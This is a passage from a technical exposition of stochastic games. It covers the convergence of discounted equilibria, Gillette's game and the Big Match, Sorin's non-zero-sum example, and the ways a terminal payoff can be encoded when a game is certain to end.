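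The single-class property guarantees a common bound H. The keep-or-send game without slips has no such bound, because player 1's relative values differ by (2 + x − 3y)/(x + y), which grows without limit as x and y approach 0. Without a common bound, limits of discounted equilibria are not always equilibria under average payoffs, as later sections show. In this game, however, the discounted equilibrium probabilities both tend to 1/2, which is an equilibrium under average payoffs.

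### How fast the equilibria converge

For the keep-or-send game with slips, the discounted equilibrium has a simple formula. Let k = (1 − γ)/γ. Player 1 is indifferent in state 1 when their normalised payoff from state 2 is 1.25k higher than from state 1, and player 2 is indifferent in state 2 when the opposite gap is also 1.25k. Solving for the probabilities as in the discounted section gives

x = 5/8 + k/1.6 and y = 7/16 − k/3.2.

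These formulas hold for γ of at least 5/8, because x exceeds 1 when γ is smaller. Player 1's payoff is exactly 1.125 from state 1 and 1.125 + 1.25k from state 2. The last column of the table shows how much a player could gain under average payoffs by deviating from the discounted equilibrium.

| γ | Player 1 sends | Player 2 sends | Player 1's payoff from state 2 | Largest gain under average payoffs |
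|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 1.542 | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | 0.694 | 0.403 | 1.264 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 0.631 | 0.434 | 1.138 | 0.002 |
| Limit | 0.625 | 0.4375 | 1.125 | 0 |

The general bound is much looser. Only differences between relative values matter, so the largest difference can replace 2H. In this game the largest difference is 10, which occurs for player 1 when both players always keep. The bound on the gain is therefore 20(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 0.2, about ninety times the actual gain.

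### Choosing equilibria that converge

The limit argument shows only that some sequence of discounted equilibria converges. If a game has several equilibria for each γ, an arbitrary choice among them could jump back and forth as γ approaches 1. Neyman's *Real Algebraic Tools in Stochastic Games* shows how to choose equilibria that converge.

For a fixed game, the conditions for a stationary equilibrium are finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities in γ, the players' probabilities and their payoffs. A set described by such conditions, or a union of finitely many such sets, is called *semialgebraic*. In the keep-or-send game, the set of equilibria has a few simple pieces. Both players keep when γ is below 5/12, player 1 sends and player 2 keeps when γ is between 5/12 and 5/8, and both randomise according to the formulas above when γ is larger. At 5/12 and at 5/8, the game has a range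 of equilibria.

To select one equilibrium for each γ, keep only those in which the first probability on the list is as large as possible. Among these, keep those with the largest second probability, and continue until a single equilibrium remains. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, eliminating variables from a semialgebraic set leaves a semialgebraic set, so the resulting function of γ is also semialgebraic. Neyman shows that, for γ close enough to 1, each selected probability equals a convergent series

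a₀ + a₁(1 − γ)^(1/M) + a₂(1 − γ)^(2/M) + …

for some positive whole number M. There are no negative powers, because a probability cannot grow without bound. The selected equilibria therefore converge as γ tends to 1, and from some γ on, each probability only rises, only falls or stays constant. Each action is eventually either always in use or never in use.

This holds for every finite stochastic game, however its transitions connect the states. We need the single-class property only to ensure that the limit is an equilibrium under average payoffs. Neyman's theorem also allows players to have different discount factors, provided these are semialgebraic functions of a common parameter. For example, 1 − γ could be t for one player and t² for another. In a single-class game, the limit of the discounted equilibria as t tends to 0 is again an equilibrium under average payoffs, since the error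 bound applies to each player separately.

*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018) uses the same algebraic structure to show that the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges as γ tends to 1. If strategies can depend on the history, the set of equilibrium payoffs may not converge. In one of the paper's examples, player 1 and then player 2 can each end the game and secure a payoff of 1/2. If neither does, they reach a state where player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0 until they jointly switch to a state where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 1 forever. If they fail to coordinate, each loses 1 at every later stage.

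Both players will enter this state only if each expects at least 1/2, and since their payoffs add up to at most 1, each must receive exactly 1/2. They must therefore switch after exactly N stages, where γᴺ = 1/2. This is possible for γ = 1/2, √(1/2), ∛(1/2) and so on, where player 2's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It is impossible for the discount factors in between, where that payoff must be 0. Both kinds of discount factor occur arbitrarily close to 1, so the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps changing as γ approaches 1. A stationary profile cannot produce the switch because its actions depend only on the current state, not on how many stages have passed.

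### One profile for all patient players

With only one player, some pure stationary strategy is optimal for every γ above a threshold. *Blackwell-Nash Equilibrium for Discrete and Continuous Time Stochastic Games* (Singh and Hemachandra, 2018) studies the corresponding property for games. A *Blackwell–Nash equilibrium* is a profile that is an equilibrium for every discount factor close enough to 1. The keep-or-send game has no stationary Blackwell–Nash equilibrium, because it has only one stationary equilibrium for each γ, and that equilibrium keeps changing as γ approaches 1.

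Singh and Hemachandra give an example in which only player 2 influences the transitions. In state 1, player 2's first action keeps the game there, and the second sends it to state 2 for one stage before it returns. For every γ, the only stationary equilibrium has player 2 using the first action with probability 2/3 and player 1 using their first action with probability (3γ + 1)/(7 + 5γ). Player 2's probability is constant because it makes player 1 indifferent between immediate rewards, which do not depend on γ. Player 1's probability varies with γ because it makes player 2 indifferent between staying in state 1 and moving to state 2 for a reward of 7 one stage later. As γ tends to 1, player 1's probability tends to 1/3, and these limiting strategies form the game's only stationary equilibrium under average payoffs.

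Pure equilibria do not have this problem. For a given pure profile, the equilibrium conditions are finitely many polynomial inequalities in γ, so the values of γ that satisfy them form finitely many intervals and isolated points. If pure stationary equilibria exist for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, one of the finitely many pure profiles must be an equilibrium for all γ near 1.

Singh and Hemachandra describe one class of games with this property. These games differ from their example only in player 1's reward, which is the sum of a part that depends on player 1's action and a part that depends on player 2's. Because player 2 still controls all transitions, player 1 has a best action in each state whatever player 2 does and whatever γ is. Once player 1 uses these actions, player 2 faces a one-player problem, which has a pure strategy that is optimal for all γ near 1.

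If small gains from deviating are acceptable, every single-class game has one stationary profile that works both for average payoffs and for all discount factors close enough to 1. This is because the error bound also applies in the other direction, so an equilibrium under average payoffs is a 4(1 − γ)H-equilibrium under discounting. In the keep-or-send game, for example, if the players use the average-payoff equilibrium, 5/8 and 7/16, when γ = 0.99, neither can gain more than about 0.005 by deviating.

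The same argument covers any weights on the stages that add up to 1 and never increase, with the weight of the first stage replacing 1 − γ. For the average of the first n stages, this weight is 1/n. A single profile is thus nearly an equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players, even if they value time differently. Neyman's 2026 paper extends this robustness to less patient players. For every ε > 0, a finite list of profiles contains an ε-equilibrium for each combination of such weights, and each profile on the list remains an ε-equilibrium when the weights change slightly. This holds for any game with a payoff that players can approximately sustain in equilibrium over all sufficiently long horizons. Neyman notes that, by Sobel's theorem, these profiles need no memory of past play in irreducible games.

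## How existence fails when average-payoff play can settle in different places

The existence proofs for single-class games need continuous average payoffs, but these payoffs can jump if play can settle in different recurrent classes. Suppose play leaves a group of states for good with probability 0.001 per stage. It leaves after 1,000 stages on average, so the average payoff depends only on where it goes next. If the probability is exactly 0, play never leaves, and the average payoff depends only on the original group. Discounted payoffs change gradually because a departure in the distant future has little weight.

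A stationary equilibrium can exist despite such jumps, as it does in the keep-or-send game without slips. Gillette's 1957 example has no stationary equilibrium.

### Gillette's three-state game

In Rogers's presentation of the game, the players have a choice only in state 1:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Reward to player 1 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | stay | 1 | 1 |
| bottom | stay | 0 | 1 |
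| top | leave | 0 | 2 |
| bottom | leave | 1 | 3 |

Once play enters state 2 or state 3, it never leaves. Player 1 receives a reward of 0 at every stage in state 2 and 1 at every stage in state 3. Player 2 always receives the negative of player 1's reward.

Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses top and y the probability that player 2 leaves. If y is positive, play eventually leaves state 1 and ends in state 3 with probability 1 − x, so player 1's average payoff is 1 − x. If y is 0, play stays in state 1 and the average payoff is x. With λ = 1 − γ, the discounted payoff is

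(λ(1 − y)x + y(1 − x)) / (λ + (1 − λ)y).

The denominator is at least λ, so the discounted payoff has no jump, but it becomes steeper as γ approaches 1. Suppose player 1 always chooses top and y rises from 0 to 0.001. The discounted payoff falls from 1 to 0.91 if γ = 0.99, and from 1 to 0.09 if γ = 0.9999. The average payoff falls from 1 to 0.

Player 1's only best reply is bottom if y is positive and top if y is 0, so in equilibrium player 1 must play one of these two actions with certainty. But player 2 wants to leave with some positive probability against top and to stay against bottom, so no pair of stationary strategies is an equilibrium. Rogers traces the failure to player 1's best reply, which remains bottom as y shrinks toward 0 but jumps to top at 0. The best replies therefore lack the closed graph that Kakutani's theorem requires.

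Roch and Wang prove that stationary equilibria can also fail to exist in zero-sum games where each player prepares for the worst transition rule in a given set. They sketch an example with three states and two actions, in which a change in a player's strategy can make the worst-case rule abruptly send play to a different recurrent class. Their statement already follows from Gillette's game, because an ordinary game is the special case where the set contains a single rule. With a larger set, the worst rule for one player may not be the worst for the other. The players' worst-case payoffs then need not add up to zero, so Shapley's argument no longer applies, even under discounting.

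### The Big Match

If we add 1 to player 2's rewards in Gillette's game and swap the players' names, we get the *Big Match*, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968. The table shows player 1's payoffs, which player 2 wants to minimize.

| Player 1 | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |
| stop | 1 at every stage from now on | 0 at every stage from now on |

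Let p be the probability that player 1 stops and q the probability that player 2 plays left. We first find the discounted value v with Shapley's one-shot game. Stopping yields q for player 1, and waiting yields λ(1 − q) + (1 − λ)v. Player 2 can choose q so that both equal v. Then q = v, and substituting this into the waiting payoff gives v = 1 − v. The value is therefore 1/2 for every discount factor, and player 2 secures it by playing left with probability 1/2 at every stage.

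Player 1 must secure 1/2 against both of player 2's actions. Against right, player 1 gets nothing by stopping and λ + (1 − λ)/2 = (1 + λ)/2 by waiting, so

(1 − p)(1 + λ)/2 = 1/2, which gives p = λ/(1 + λ).

This p also yields 1/2 against left, because p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)/2 = 1/2. At γ = 0.99, player 1 stops with probability about 0.0099 per stage, or after 101 stages on average.

This strategy works because, for every γ, half of the total discount weight falls on average on the stages where player 1 waits, and half on the stages from the stop onwards. If player 2 always plays left, player 1 earns 0 while waiting and 1 from the stop onwards, and these payoffs are swapped if player 2 always plays right.

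As γ tends to 1, p tends to 0. In the limit player 1 never stops, so player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always playing left. If p is positive, player 1 eventually stops, so under average payoffs player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always playing right. Every stationary strategy of player 1 therefore guarantees exactly 0, although player 2 cannot guarantee keeping player 1 below 1/2.

The game does not even have a stationary ε-equilibrium when ε < 1/3. If p is positive, player 1's average payoff is q. Player 2 can gain q by always playing right, and player 1 can gain 1 − 2q by never stopping. At least one of these gains is 1/3 or more. If p is 0, player 2 can gain 1 − q and player 1 can gain 2q − 1, and again at least one of the gains is 1/3 or more.

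### Weaker forms of continuity

Lozovanu and Pickl also state an existence theorem for average games with several recurrent classes. They choose the starting state at random, giving every state positive probability, and treat each player's average payoff as a function of the stationary profile. According to the theorem, a stationary equilibrium exists if all these functions are continuous. The proof has a gap, because it relies on a general version of the quasi-concavity lemma that the two-state example with "stay" and "go" contradicts. The Big Match is not a counterexample to the theorem, because its average payoffs are not continuous.

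They remark that the theorem also holds if the payoffs are only *graph-continuous*, a condition from a 1986 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. A player's payoff is graph-continuous if, at every profile, the player can respond to small changes in the others' strategies with a strategy, possibly far from their original one, that changes their own payoff only slightly.

The Big Match satisfies this condition. Player 1's payoff is q when p is positive and 1 − q when p = 0. For any fixed p, this payoff varies continuously with q, so player 1 can keep p fixed. Player 2 can keep q fixed while p is positive. If p rises slightly from 0, player 2 can switch from playing left with probability q to playing left with probability 1 − q, which leaves the payoff unchanged.

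In this game, a mixture of two of a player's strategies is also never better than both or worse than both, which is the property Lozovanu and Pickl derive from their lemma. Player 1's payoff is the same for every positive p, and player 2's is linear in q. The Big Match thus meets all the conditions in the remark but has no stationary equilibrium, so the remark is false as worded. Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem also requires that no player's payoff suddenly drop at a limit. The Big Match violates this condition because, if player 2 always plays left, player 1's average payoff is 1 for every positive p but 0 at p = 0.

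*Stationary Nash Equilibria for Two-Player Average Stochastic Games* also relies on graph continuity. It states that this condition may fail with three or more players and cites a three-player game without a stationary equilibrium. The Big Match shows that existence can fail with two players even when the condition holds.

### How player 1 can secure nearly one half

Player 1 gains nothing by making the probability of stopping depend only on the stage number. For any such plan and any ε > 0, there is a stage after which the chance of a first stop is below ε. Player 2 can play right until that stage and left from then on. Stopping before that stage yields 0, as does never stopping, so player 1 gets at most ε.

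To do better, player 1 must react to player 2's choices. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a strategy that does this. Let m be the number of times player 2 has played right minus the number of times player 2 has played left, and let M be a fixed whole number. At each stage, player 1 stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

With M = 9, the stopping probability is 1/100 at the start. Five rights in a row would lower it to 1/225, and nine lefts in a row would raise it to 1. Player 1 receives a payoff for waiting when player 2 plays right, so stopping becomes less urgent. Waiting yields nothing when player 2 plays left, but lefts make it more likely that player 2 will be playing left when player 1 stops.

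To see what the strategy guarantees, credit player 1 with 1/2 for every stage before the stop and with the actual payoff from the stop onwards. Let c(M) = M/(2(M + 1)). The expected credit at every stage is at least c(M), which Renault proves by induction on the number of stages. If player 2 opens with left, player 1 stops and receives 1 forever with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise continues as if M were one smaller. This gives an expected credit of at least

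1/(M + 1)² + (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) c(M − 1) = c(M).

If player 2 opens with right, stopping yields 0, and otherwise player 1 continues as if M were one larger. The expected credit is then at least

(1 − 1/(M + 1)²) c(M + 1) = c(M).

The probability of stopping is chosen so that both cases give the same bound. Before the stop, player 1 earns 1 for every right. Lefts can never outnumber rights by more than M, because player 1 stops for certain once m reaches −M. The actual rewards therefore fall short of the credits by at most M/2 in total, and player 1's expected average over the first T stages is at least c(M) − M/(2T), whatever player 2 does. For M = 9 and T = 900, this is 0.445. A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 but requires more stages.

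History can help a player even when the opponent ignores it. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) analyses a variant of the Big Match in which player 2 may use only stationary strategies. Player 1 has a simple strategy that is nearly optimal for all discount factors close to 1, but no strategy that depends only on the stage and the current state achieves this.

### Zero-sum games in general

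In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a *uniform value*. For every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that guarantees this value to within ε over every sufficiently long horizon and for every discount factor close enough to 1. The uniform value equals the limit of the discounted values.

In the strategy that Renault describes, player 1 acts at each stage as if discounting with some weight λ on the present, and adjusts λ as play proceeds:

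1. Player 1 keeps a score. After each stage, player 1 adds the reward, subtracts the discounted value of the new state for the current λ, and adds a small margin. The score may not fall below its starting level.
2. A higher score leads to a smaller λ, so player 1 becomes more patient after good rewards and less patient after poor ones.
3. In the current state, player 1 uses the optimal stationary strategy for the current λ.

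In the Big Match, rewards from waiting raise the score, which lowers the stopping probability λ/(1 + λ), much as in the strategy that counts lefts and rights.

The proof relies on the fact that the discounted values, like the equilibrium probabilities in the previous section, can be written as a convergent series in fractional powers of λ. These values therefore change little when λ changes slightly, and the expected value of the current state stays close to its initial level. If the rewards fell short of this level for long, the score would repeatedly return to its floor. The proof rules this out by bounding the expected number of stages at which the score is at its floor.

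The guarantee also depends on how the players average. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, considers every averaging rule that gives a stream of rewards the same score if it starts one stage later. Such a rule can put all its weight on longer and longer blocks of stages, spaced so far apart that they don't affect the ordinary average. Suppose player 2 plays left with a small probability at each stage, so player 1 gains little by stopping. If player 1 waits forever, player 2 will almost surely play runs of lefts of every length, and a rule that counts only those runs gives player 1 a score of 0.

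Neyman constructs a fixed rule under which the Big Match has no value: player 1 cannot guarantee any positive payoff, and player 2 cannot guarantee keeping player 1's payoff below 1/2. This cannot happen in a one-player problem, because a pure stationary strategy that is optimal for all γ near 1 is optimal under every such rule.

Some zero-sum games with several recurrent classes do have optimal stationary strategies under average payoffs. Neyman lists games where the players take turns and games where one player controls all the transitions. The Big Match belongs to neither group because player 1 decides when to stop, but both players' choices determine what follows.

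### Sorin's example

In the Big Match, the limit of the discounted equilibria is not an equilibrium under average payoffs, but the limit of their payoffs is still the value of the average-payoff game. In games that are not zero-sum, even the limit payoffs may not come from any average-payoff equilibrium. Sorin's 1986 example keeps player 1's payoffs from the Big Match and changes player 2's. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

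| Player 1 | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 and 1, and play continues | 1 and 0, and play continues |
| stop | 1 and 0 at every stage from now on | 0 and 2 at every stage from now on |

Both players must randomise in a discounted stationary equilibrium. If player 2 always played left, player 1 would stop, and player 2 would then prefer right. If player 2 always played right, player 1 would wait, and player 2 would prefer left. Player 1 is indifferent under the same condition as in the Big Match, so player 2 plays left with probability 1/2 and player 1's payoff is 1/2. Let w be player 2's payoff. Player 2 obtains

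- (1 − p)(λ + (1 − λ)w) from left,
- 2p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)w from right.

These are equal when (1 − p)λ = 2p, so p = λ/(2 + λ). Setting w equal to the payoff from left then gives 3λw = 2λ, so w = 2/3. The equilibrium payoffs are therefore 1/2 and 2/3 for every discount factor. Sorin's *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* shows that these are the only equilibrium payoffs, both under discounting and over a fixed finite number of stages.

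Two thirds of the discounted weight falls on the waiting stages, where each player earns 1/2 on average. The remaining third falls on the stages from the stop onwards, where player 1 earns 1/2 and player 2 earns 1 on average. Under average payoffs, the weight cannot be split this way. When player 2 plays left half the time, only the stages after the stop count if p is positive, so player 1 earns 1/2 and player 2 earns 1, but only the waiting stages count if p is 0, so each player earns 1/2.

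The payoffs 1/2 and 2/3 are not equilibrium payoffs of the undiscounted game, even if strategies may use the history. After any history, player 1 can secure nearly 1/2 with the Big Match strategy, and player 2 can secure 2/3 by playing left with probability 2/3. Their equilibrium payoffs must therefore sum to at least 7/6, but the sum is only 1 in any stage where player 1 waits, so player 1 must eventually stop with probability 1. Once player 1 stops, twice player 1's payoff plus player 2's payoff equals 2 on average, whereas payoffs of 1/2 and 2/3 would give only 5/3.

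Sorin shows that the undiscounted equilibrium payoffs are exactly those where each player receives at least what they can secure and neither could receive more without the other receiving less. For this game, they form the line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). To obtain payoffs close to (1/2, 1), player 2 plays left half the time, and player 1 stops with a very small probability at each stage. Player 2 would like to play right more often, in the hope of receiving 2 forever, so player 1 tracks player 2's choices and, if player 2 plays right too often, switches to a strategy that holds player 2 to about 2/3. The stopping probability must be small enough that player 1 is likely to detect such a deviation before stopping.

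Renault and Ziliotto note that the limit of the discounted equilibrium payoffs and the set of undiscounted equilibrium payoffs can have no payoffs in common, although neither is empty.

### When one player averages and the other discounts

*Average-discounted equilibria in stochastic games* (1999) studies games in which player 1 cares about the long-run average payoff and player 2 discounts future payoffs. Such a game has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, but it may have no exact equilibrium, even if strategies can depend on the history of play.

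The Big Match becomes easier with these preferences because the players care about different parts of the game. Suppose player 2 always plays left and player 1 stops at each stage with a positive probability p below λ/(1 + λ). Player 1 eventually stops and gets an average payoff of 1, the highest possible. Player 2 prefers left because player 1 will probably wait for a long time, and playing left gives player 1 a payoff of 0 at each stage of waiting. These strategies form an exact stationary equilibrium. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, player 1's payoff is only 0.09 when discounted at player 2's rate.

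If player 1 instead discounts payoffs and player 2 averages them, the game has no exact stationary equilibrium. If player 1 stops with any positive probability p, player 2 must always play right, and player 1's best reply is then never to stop. But if player 1 never stops, player 2 must always play left, and player 1 then wants to stop. A stationary ε-equilibrium still exists, in which player 2 always plays right and player 1 stops with a tiny probability. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, player 1 could gain only about 0.01 by never stopping, and player 2 could gain nothing by deviating. The paper also describes ε-equilibria in which the players wait until the discounting player no longer cares about later rewards, then cooperate to give the averaging player the highest feasible reward.

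### What exists without the single-class property

In general games with average payoffs, researchers look for ε-equilibria in strategies that may depend on the history of play. As with the uniform value, they want a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium over all sufficiently long horizons. An *absorbing game*, such as the Big Match, has only one state that play can leave. Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that every two-player absorbing game has such ε-equilibria, as *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games* (2020) recounts. Nicolas Vieille extended the result to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000.

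Solan proved the corresponding result for three-player absorbing games in 1999. The question remains open for three-player games with several states that play can leave, and for absorbing games with four or more players. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) calls the latter a major open problem. Some special cases are settled for any number of players. Neyman's paper on robust optimization credits Thuijsman and Raghavan with a 1997 proof for games where the players take turns. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) adds a class of absorbing games with terminal payoffs only. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* proves existence for three-player stopping games, and for more players under a condition on the random information they receive.

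Existence is easier to prove if a mediator can send the players private signals. In 2002, Solan and Vieille proved that every finite stochastic game has an ε-equilibrium if the mediator may send signals at every stage. Solan and Rakesh Vohra showed in the same year that, in absorbing games, signals sent once before play begins are enough. Without a mediator, existence for three or more players was still an open question in November 2026.

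## Terminal payoffs when the game is certain to end

Many games end naturally. A duel ends when one side has lost, and a negotiation ends when the parties sign or walk away. In these games, the players care about a single payoff r, which depends on how the game ends. In the formal model, however, play goes on forever and every stage has a reward. *On Terminating Stochastic Games* (Mine, Yamada and Osaki, 1970) treats the end as arrival in a state that play never leaves. A modeller must still decide which rewards the players receive in that state, and this decision can change the equilibria.

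Suppose that termination is certain, meaning that every profile reaches a terminal state with probability 1. The pruning test described earlier checks this property.

### Three ways to encode a terminal payoff

Let T be the number of stages that the players complete before the game ends, and let all rewards before the end be 0.

The simplest encoding is a *one-off payment*, in which the players receive r when they reach the terminal state, at stage T + 1, and 0 from then on. A single reward has no effect on a long-run average, so every player's average payoff is 0 under every strategy profile, and every profile is an equilibrium. Under discounting, the reward at stage T + 1 has weight γᵀ, so the payoff is the expected value of γᵀr. Normalising would multiply this by 1 − γ, which wouldn't change anyone's choices but would make all payoffs tend to 0 as γ approaches 1.

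With a *permanent payment*, the players receive r at every stage after the end. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, use this encoding, and so does the Big Match. The average payoff is the mean of r, however long the game takes. The normalised discounted payoff is the mean of

(1 − γ)(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + …) r = γᵀr,

the same as for a one-off payment without normalisation.

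With *restarts*, the players receive r in the last stage of a round, and the next stage begins a new round in the initial state. As in the earlier reduction to a discounted game, the average payoff is the mean total payoff per round divided by the mean round length. Here, that is the mean of r divided by the mean of T.

A modeller can also keep the one-off payment and add up the rewards instead of averaging them. The total is r, so the expected total equals the average payoff with a permanent payment.

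### One decision under each encoding

Suppose a single player can either take a payoff of 1, which ends the game after one stage, or wait. Waiting has a 0.1 probability of ending the game with a payoff of 1.5, and otherwise the player faces the same choice again. A player who always waits is sure to get 1.5, after ten stages on average.

The discounted payoff W from always waiting satisfies W = γ(0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9W), so

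W = 0.15γ / (1 − 0.9γ).

Taking yields γ, so waiting is better only if 0.15 > 1 − 0.9γ, which requires γ > 17/18 (about 0.944).

| Payoff model | Take | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, one-off payment | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| Average, permanent payment | 1 | 1.5 | wait |
| Average, restarts | 1 | 0.15 | take |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.711 | take |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.362 | wait |

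The discounted rows apply if the payment is permanent, or if it is one-off and not normalised. If the game restarts, taking is better for every γ, because the player earns 1 at each stage by taking and 0.15 on average by waiting.

The right way to encode the end of the game depends on what the player can do afterward. A player who has only one opportunity and loses nothing by delaying should wait. But if a new opportunity follows immediately, a player who takes each one right away collects about 10 in the time it takes to get 1.5 by waiting.

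When a terminal payoff is paid forever, delay can lower the average over a finite number of stages but not the long-run average. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* notes that, when all terminal payoffs are positive, the average over the first N stages never falls as N grows and converges to the mean of r. In the example, taking yields (N − 1)/N over N stages, and always waiting yields 1.5 × (1 − 10(1 − 0.9ᴺ)/N). Waiting yields more only if N is at least 27.

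### How discounting affects timing

The factor γᵀ shrinks as T grows, so a player who expects a gain wants the game to end soon, and a player who expects a loss wants it to last. Suppose the player in the example must pay 1 or 1.5 instead of receiving these amounts. If γ is below 17/18, the player waits, even though waiting is certain to lead eventually to the larger payment.

If a player's terminal payoffs are all positive, discounting gives that player a reason to move the game towards its end. Simon (2011), in *A Proof of the Vieille result using a kind of discount factor*, uses this effect to prove that approximate equilibria exist in certain two-player games. Ordinary discounting also penalises time spent in other states after the player's choice, so Simon discounts only returns to the state where the player made that choice.

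Discounting also makes the level of the terminal payoffs matter. If we subtract 2 from both payoffs in the original example, taking yields −1 and waiting eventually yields −0.5. Waiting is then better for every γ, not only for γ above 17/18. With a permanent payment and averages, adding the same constant to all of a player's terminal payoffs doesn't affect the players' incentives. Under discounting it can, because the reward during play stays at 0. The modeller therefore has to decide whether an unfinished game is worth 0 per stage to the players.

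Uncertainty about T also affects the discounted payoff, even when the mean of T is fixed. If γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 that arrives after exactly ten stages is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the gain instead arrives with probability 0.1 per stage, it still takes ten stages on average but is worth about 0.47, because arriving a few stages early raises the discounted value more than arriving equally late lowers it. A player facing a loss prefers the fixed date, since the expected discounted loss is then smaller.

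### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

A game with two terminal states is never single-class, so the existence theorem for single-class games does not apply to the mean terminal payoff. In the Big Match, payoffs jump because a small change in strategy can create a new recurrent class. This cannot happen when termination is certain, because the terminal states are then the only recurrent classes under every strategy profile. The players influence only the chance of reaching each terminal state.

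For a stationary profile x, let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the nonterminal states. Let bᵢ(s) be the sum, over all terminal states, of the probability of moving there from s in one stage times player i's payoff there. Player i's mean terminal payoff uᵢ then satisfies

uᵢ = bᵢ + Quᵢ, and therefore uᵢ = (I − Q)⁻¹ bᵢ.

To see that I − Q is invertible, suppose v = Qv. Then v = Qⁿv for every n. The entries of Qⁿ are the probabilities of being in each nonterminal state after n stages, which tend to 0 because termination is certain. So v = 0. The determinant of I − Q is therefore never zero, so uᵢ is continuous in the players' probabilities.

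The rest of the proof follows the one for discounted payoffs. In the one-shot game for each nonterminal state, player i now receives the terminal payoff if the game ends and uᵢ(s′) if play moves to a nonterminal state s′. Since uᵢ is continuous, Kakutani's theorem again gives a profile x in which every player uses a best reply in each of these games.

Now let player i deviate from this x, possibly using the history. Define the player's credit after n stages as the terminal payoff if the game has ended and uᵢ of the current state if it has not. No action raises the expected credit, so it is at most uᵢ(s₁) for every n. By the bound from the pruning test, the chance that play is still going after n stages tends to 0 even if the player uses the history. The expected credit therefore tends to the mean terminal payoff from the deviation, which is then at most uᵢ(s₁), so x is a stationary equilibrium.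 The shrinking chance of still being in play removes the influence of the distant future, as the factor γⁿ did in the discounted proof.

Discounted games always have a stationary equilibrium, so one exists under both models, but the two equilibria may differ. At γ = 0.9, the player in the example chooses to take under discounting but to wait under the permanent-payment average.

The difference shrinks as γ approaches 1. Suppose every terminal payoff is at most R in absolute value, and let L be the longest expected time to the end under any strategies the players choose. If T is the time when the game ends, 1 − γᵀ is at most (1 − γ)T, so discounting changes a player's expected payoff by at most (1 − γ)RL. A stationary equilibrium of the discounted game is therefore a 2(1 − γ)RL-equilibrium for the mean terminal payoff. Any limit of such equilibria as γ tends to 1 is an exact equilibrium.

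The proof of Rogers's theorem for single-class games also gives this result. Merging all the terminal states into one, and giving each player a one-off payment in the stage that ends the game, produces a single-class game. The theorem alone is not enough, because all average payoffs in this game are 0, but its proof selects an equilibrium that satisfies the optimality equation in the transient states too. Since the average payoff is 0, the relative value of a state is the total reward a player can expect from there, which is the mean terminal payoff. The selected equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium for the mean terminal payoff.

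The direct proof also works if the players accumulate rewards until the game ends. The expected reward in each state then becomes part of bᵢ. For zero-sum games, Sorin notes that Shapley's one-shot method also applies to rewards accumulated until a random stopping time, provided the expected total is finite.

With infinitely many states, certain termination is not enough for this kind of proof, because the expected time to the end may have no upper bound. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, require that this time have a common bound for all profiles and that the chance of a very long game shrink to zero uniformly. In a finite game, both conditions follow from certain termination. They prove the theorem using a fixed point among the expected numbers of visits to states and actions, and they also cover players who must satisfy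 constraints on other payoffs. The theorem applies to very general state spaces and includes discounted games as a special case. With a continuum of states, its continuity conditions must be strong enough to exclude games like Levy and McLennan's counterexample.

The equilibrium may involve irrational numbers even if all the data are rational. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. If their choices differ, the game ends and both get 0. If both choose heads, the game ends and player 1 gets 1 from player 2. If both choose tails, the game ends with that same payoff with probability 1/2, and otherwise starts again with no payment. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability √2 − 1, about 0.414, which is also player 1's expected payoff. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that every real root of a polynomial with rational coefficients is the value of some zero-sum game of this kind,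 with one nonterminal state, rational data and a positive chance of ending at every stage.

### The three-gambler game

Kehagias, Gkyzis and colleagues (2024), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Three-Gambler Ruin Game*, study a game with three terminal states. Three gamblers have K dollars between them. In each round, chance selects one of the players who still have money, and that player chooses an opponent to play for one dollar. The probability of winning the dollar depends only on who plays whom and is strictly between 0 and 1. Players without money drop out, and the game ends when one player has all K dollars. The winner gets 1 and the others 0, so a player's mean terminal payoff is their probability of winning.

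The game is certain to end. If δ is the smallest winning probability, player 1 loses a dollar with probability at least δ/3 in every round while all three are playing, whichever opponents the players choose. A run of such losses eliminates player 1, and a similar run eliminates one of the other two. The game therefore has a stationary equilibrium by the matrix argument.

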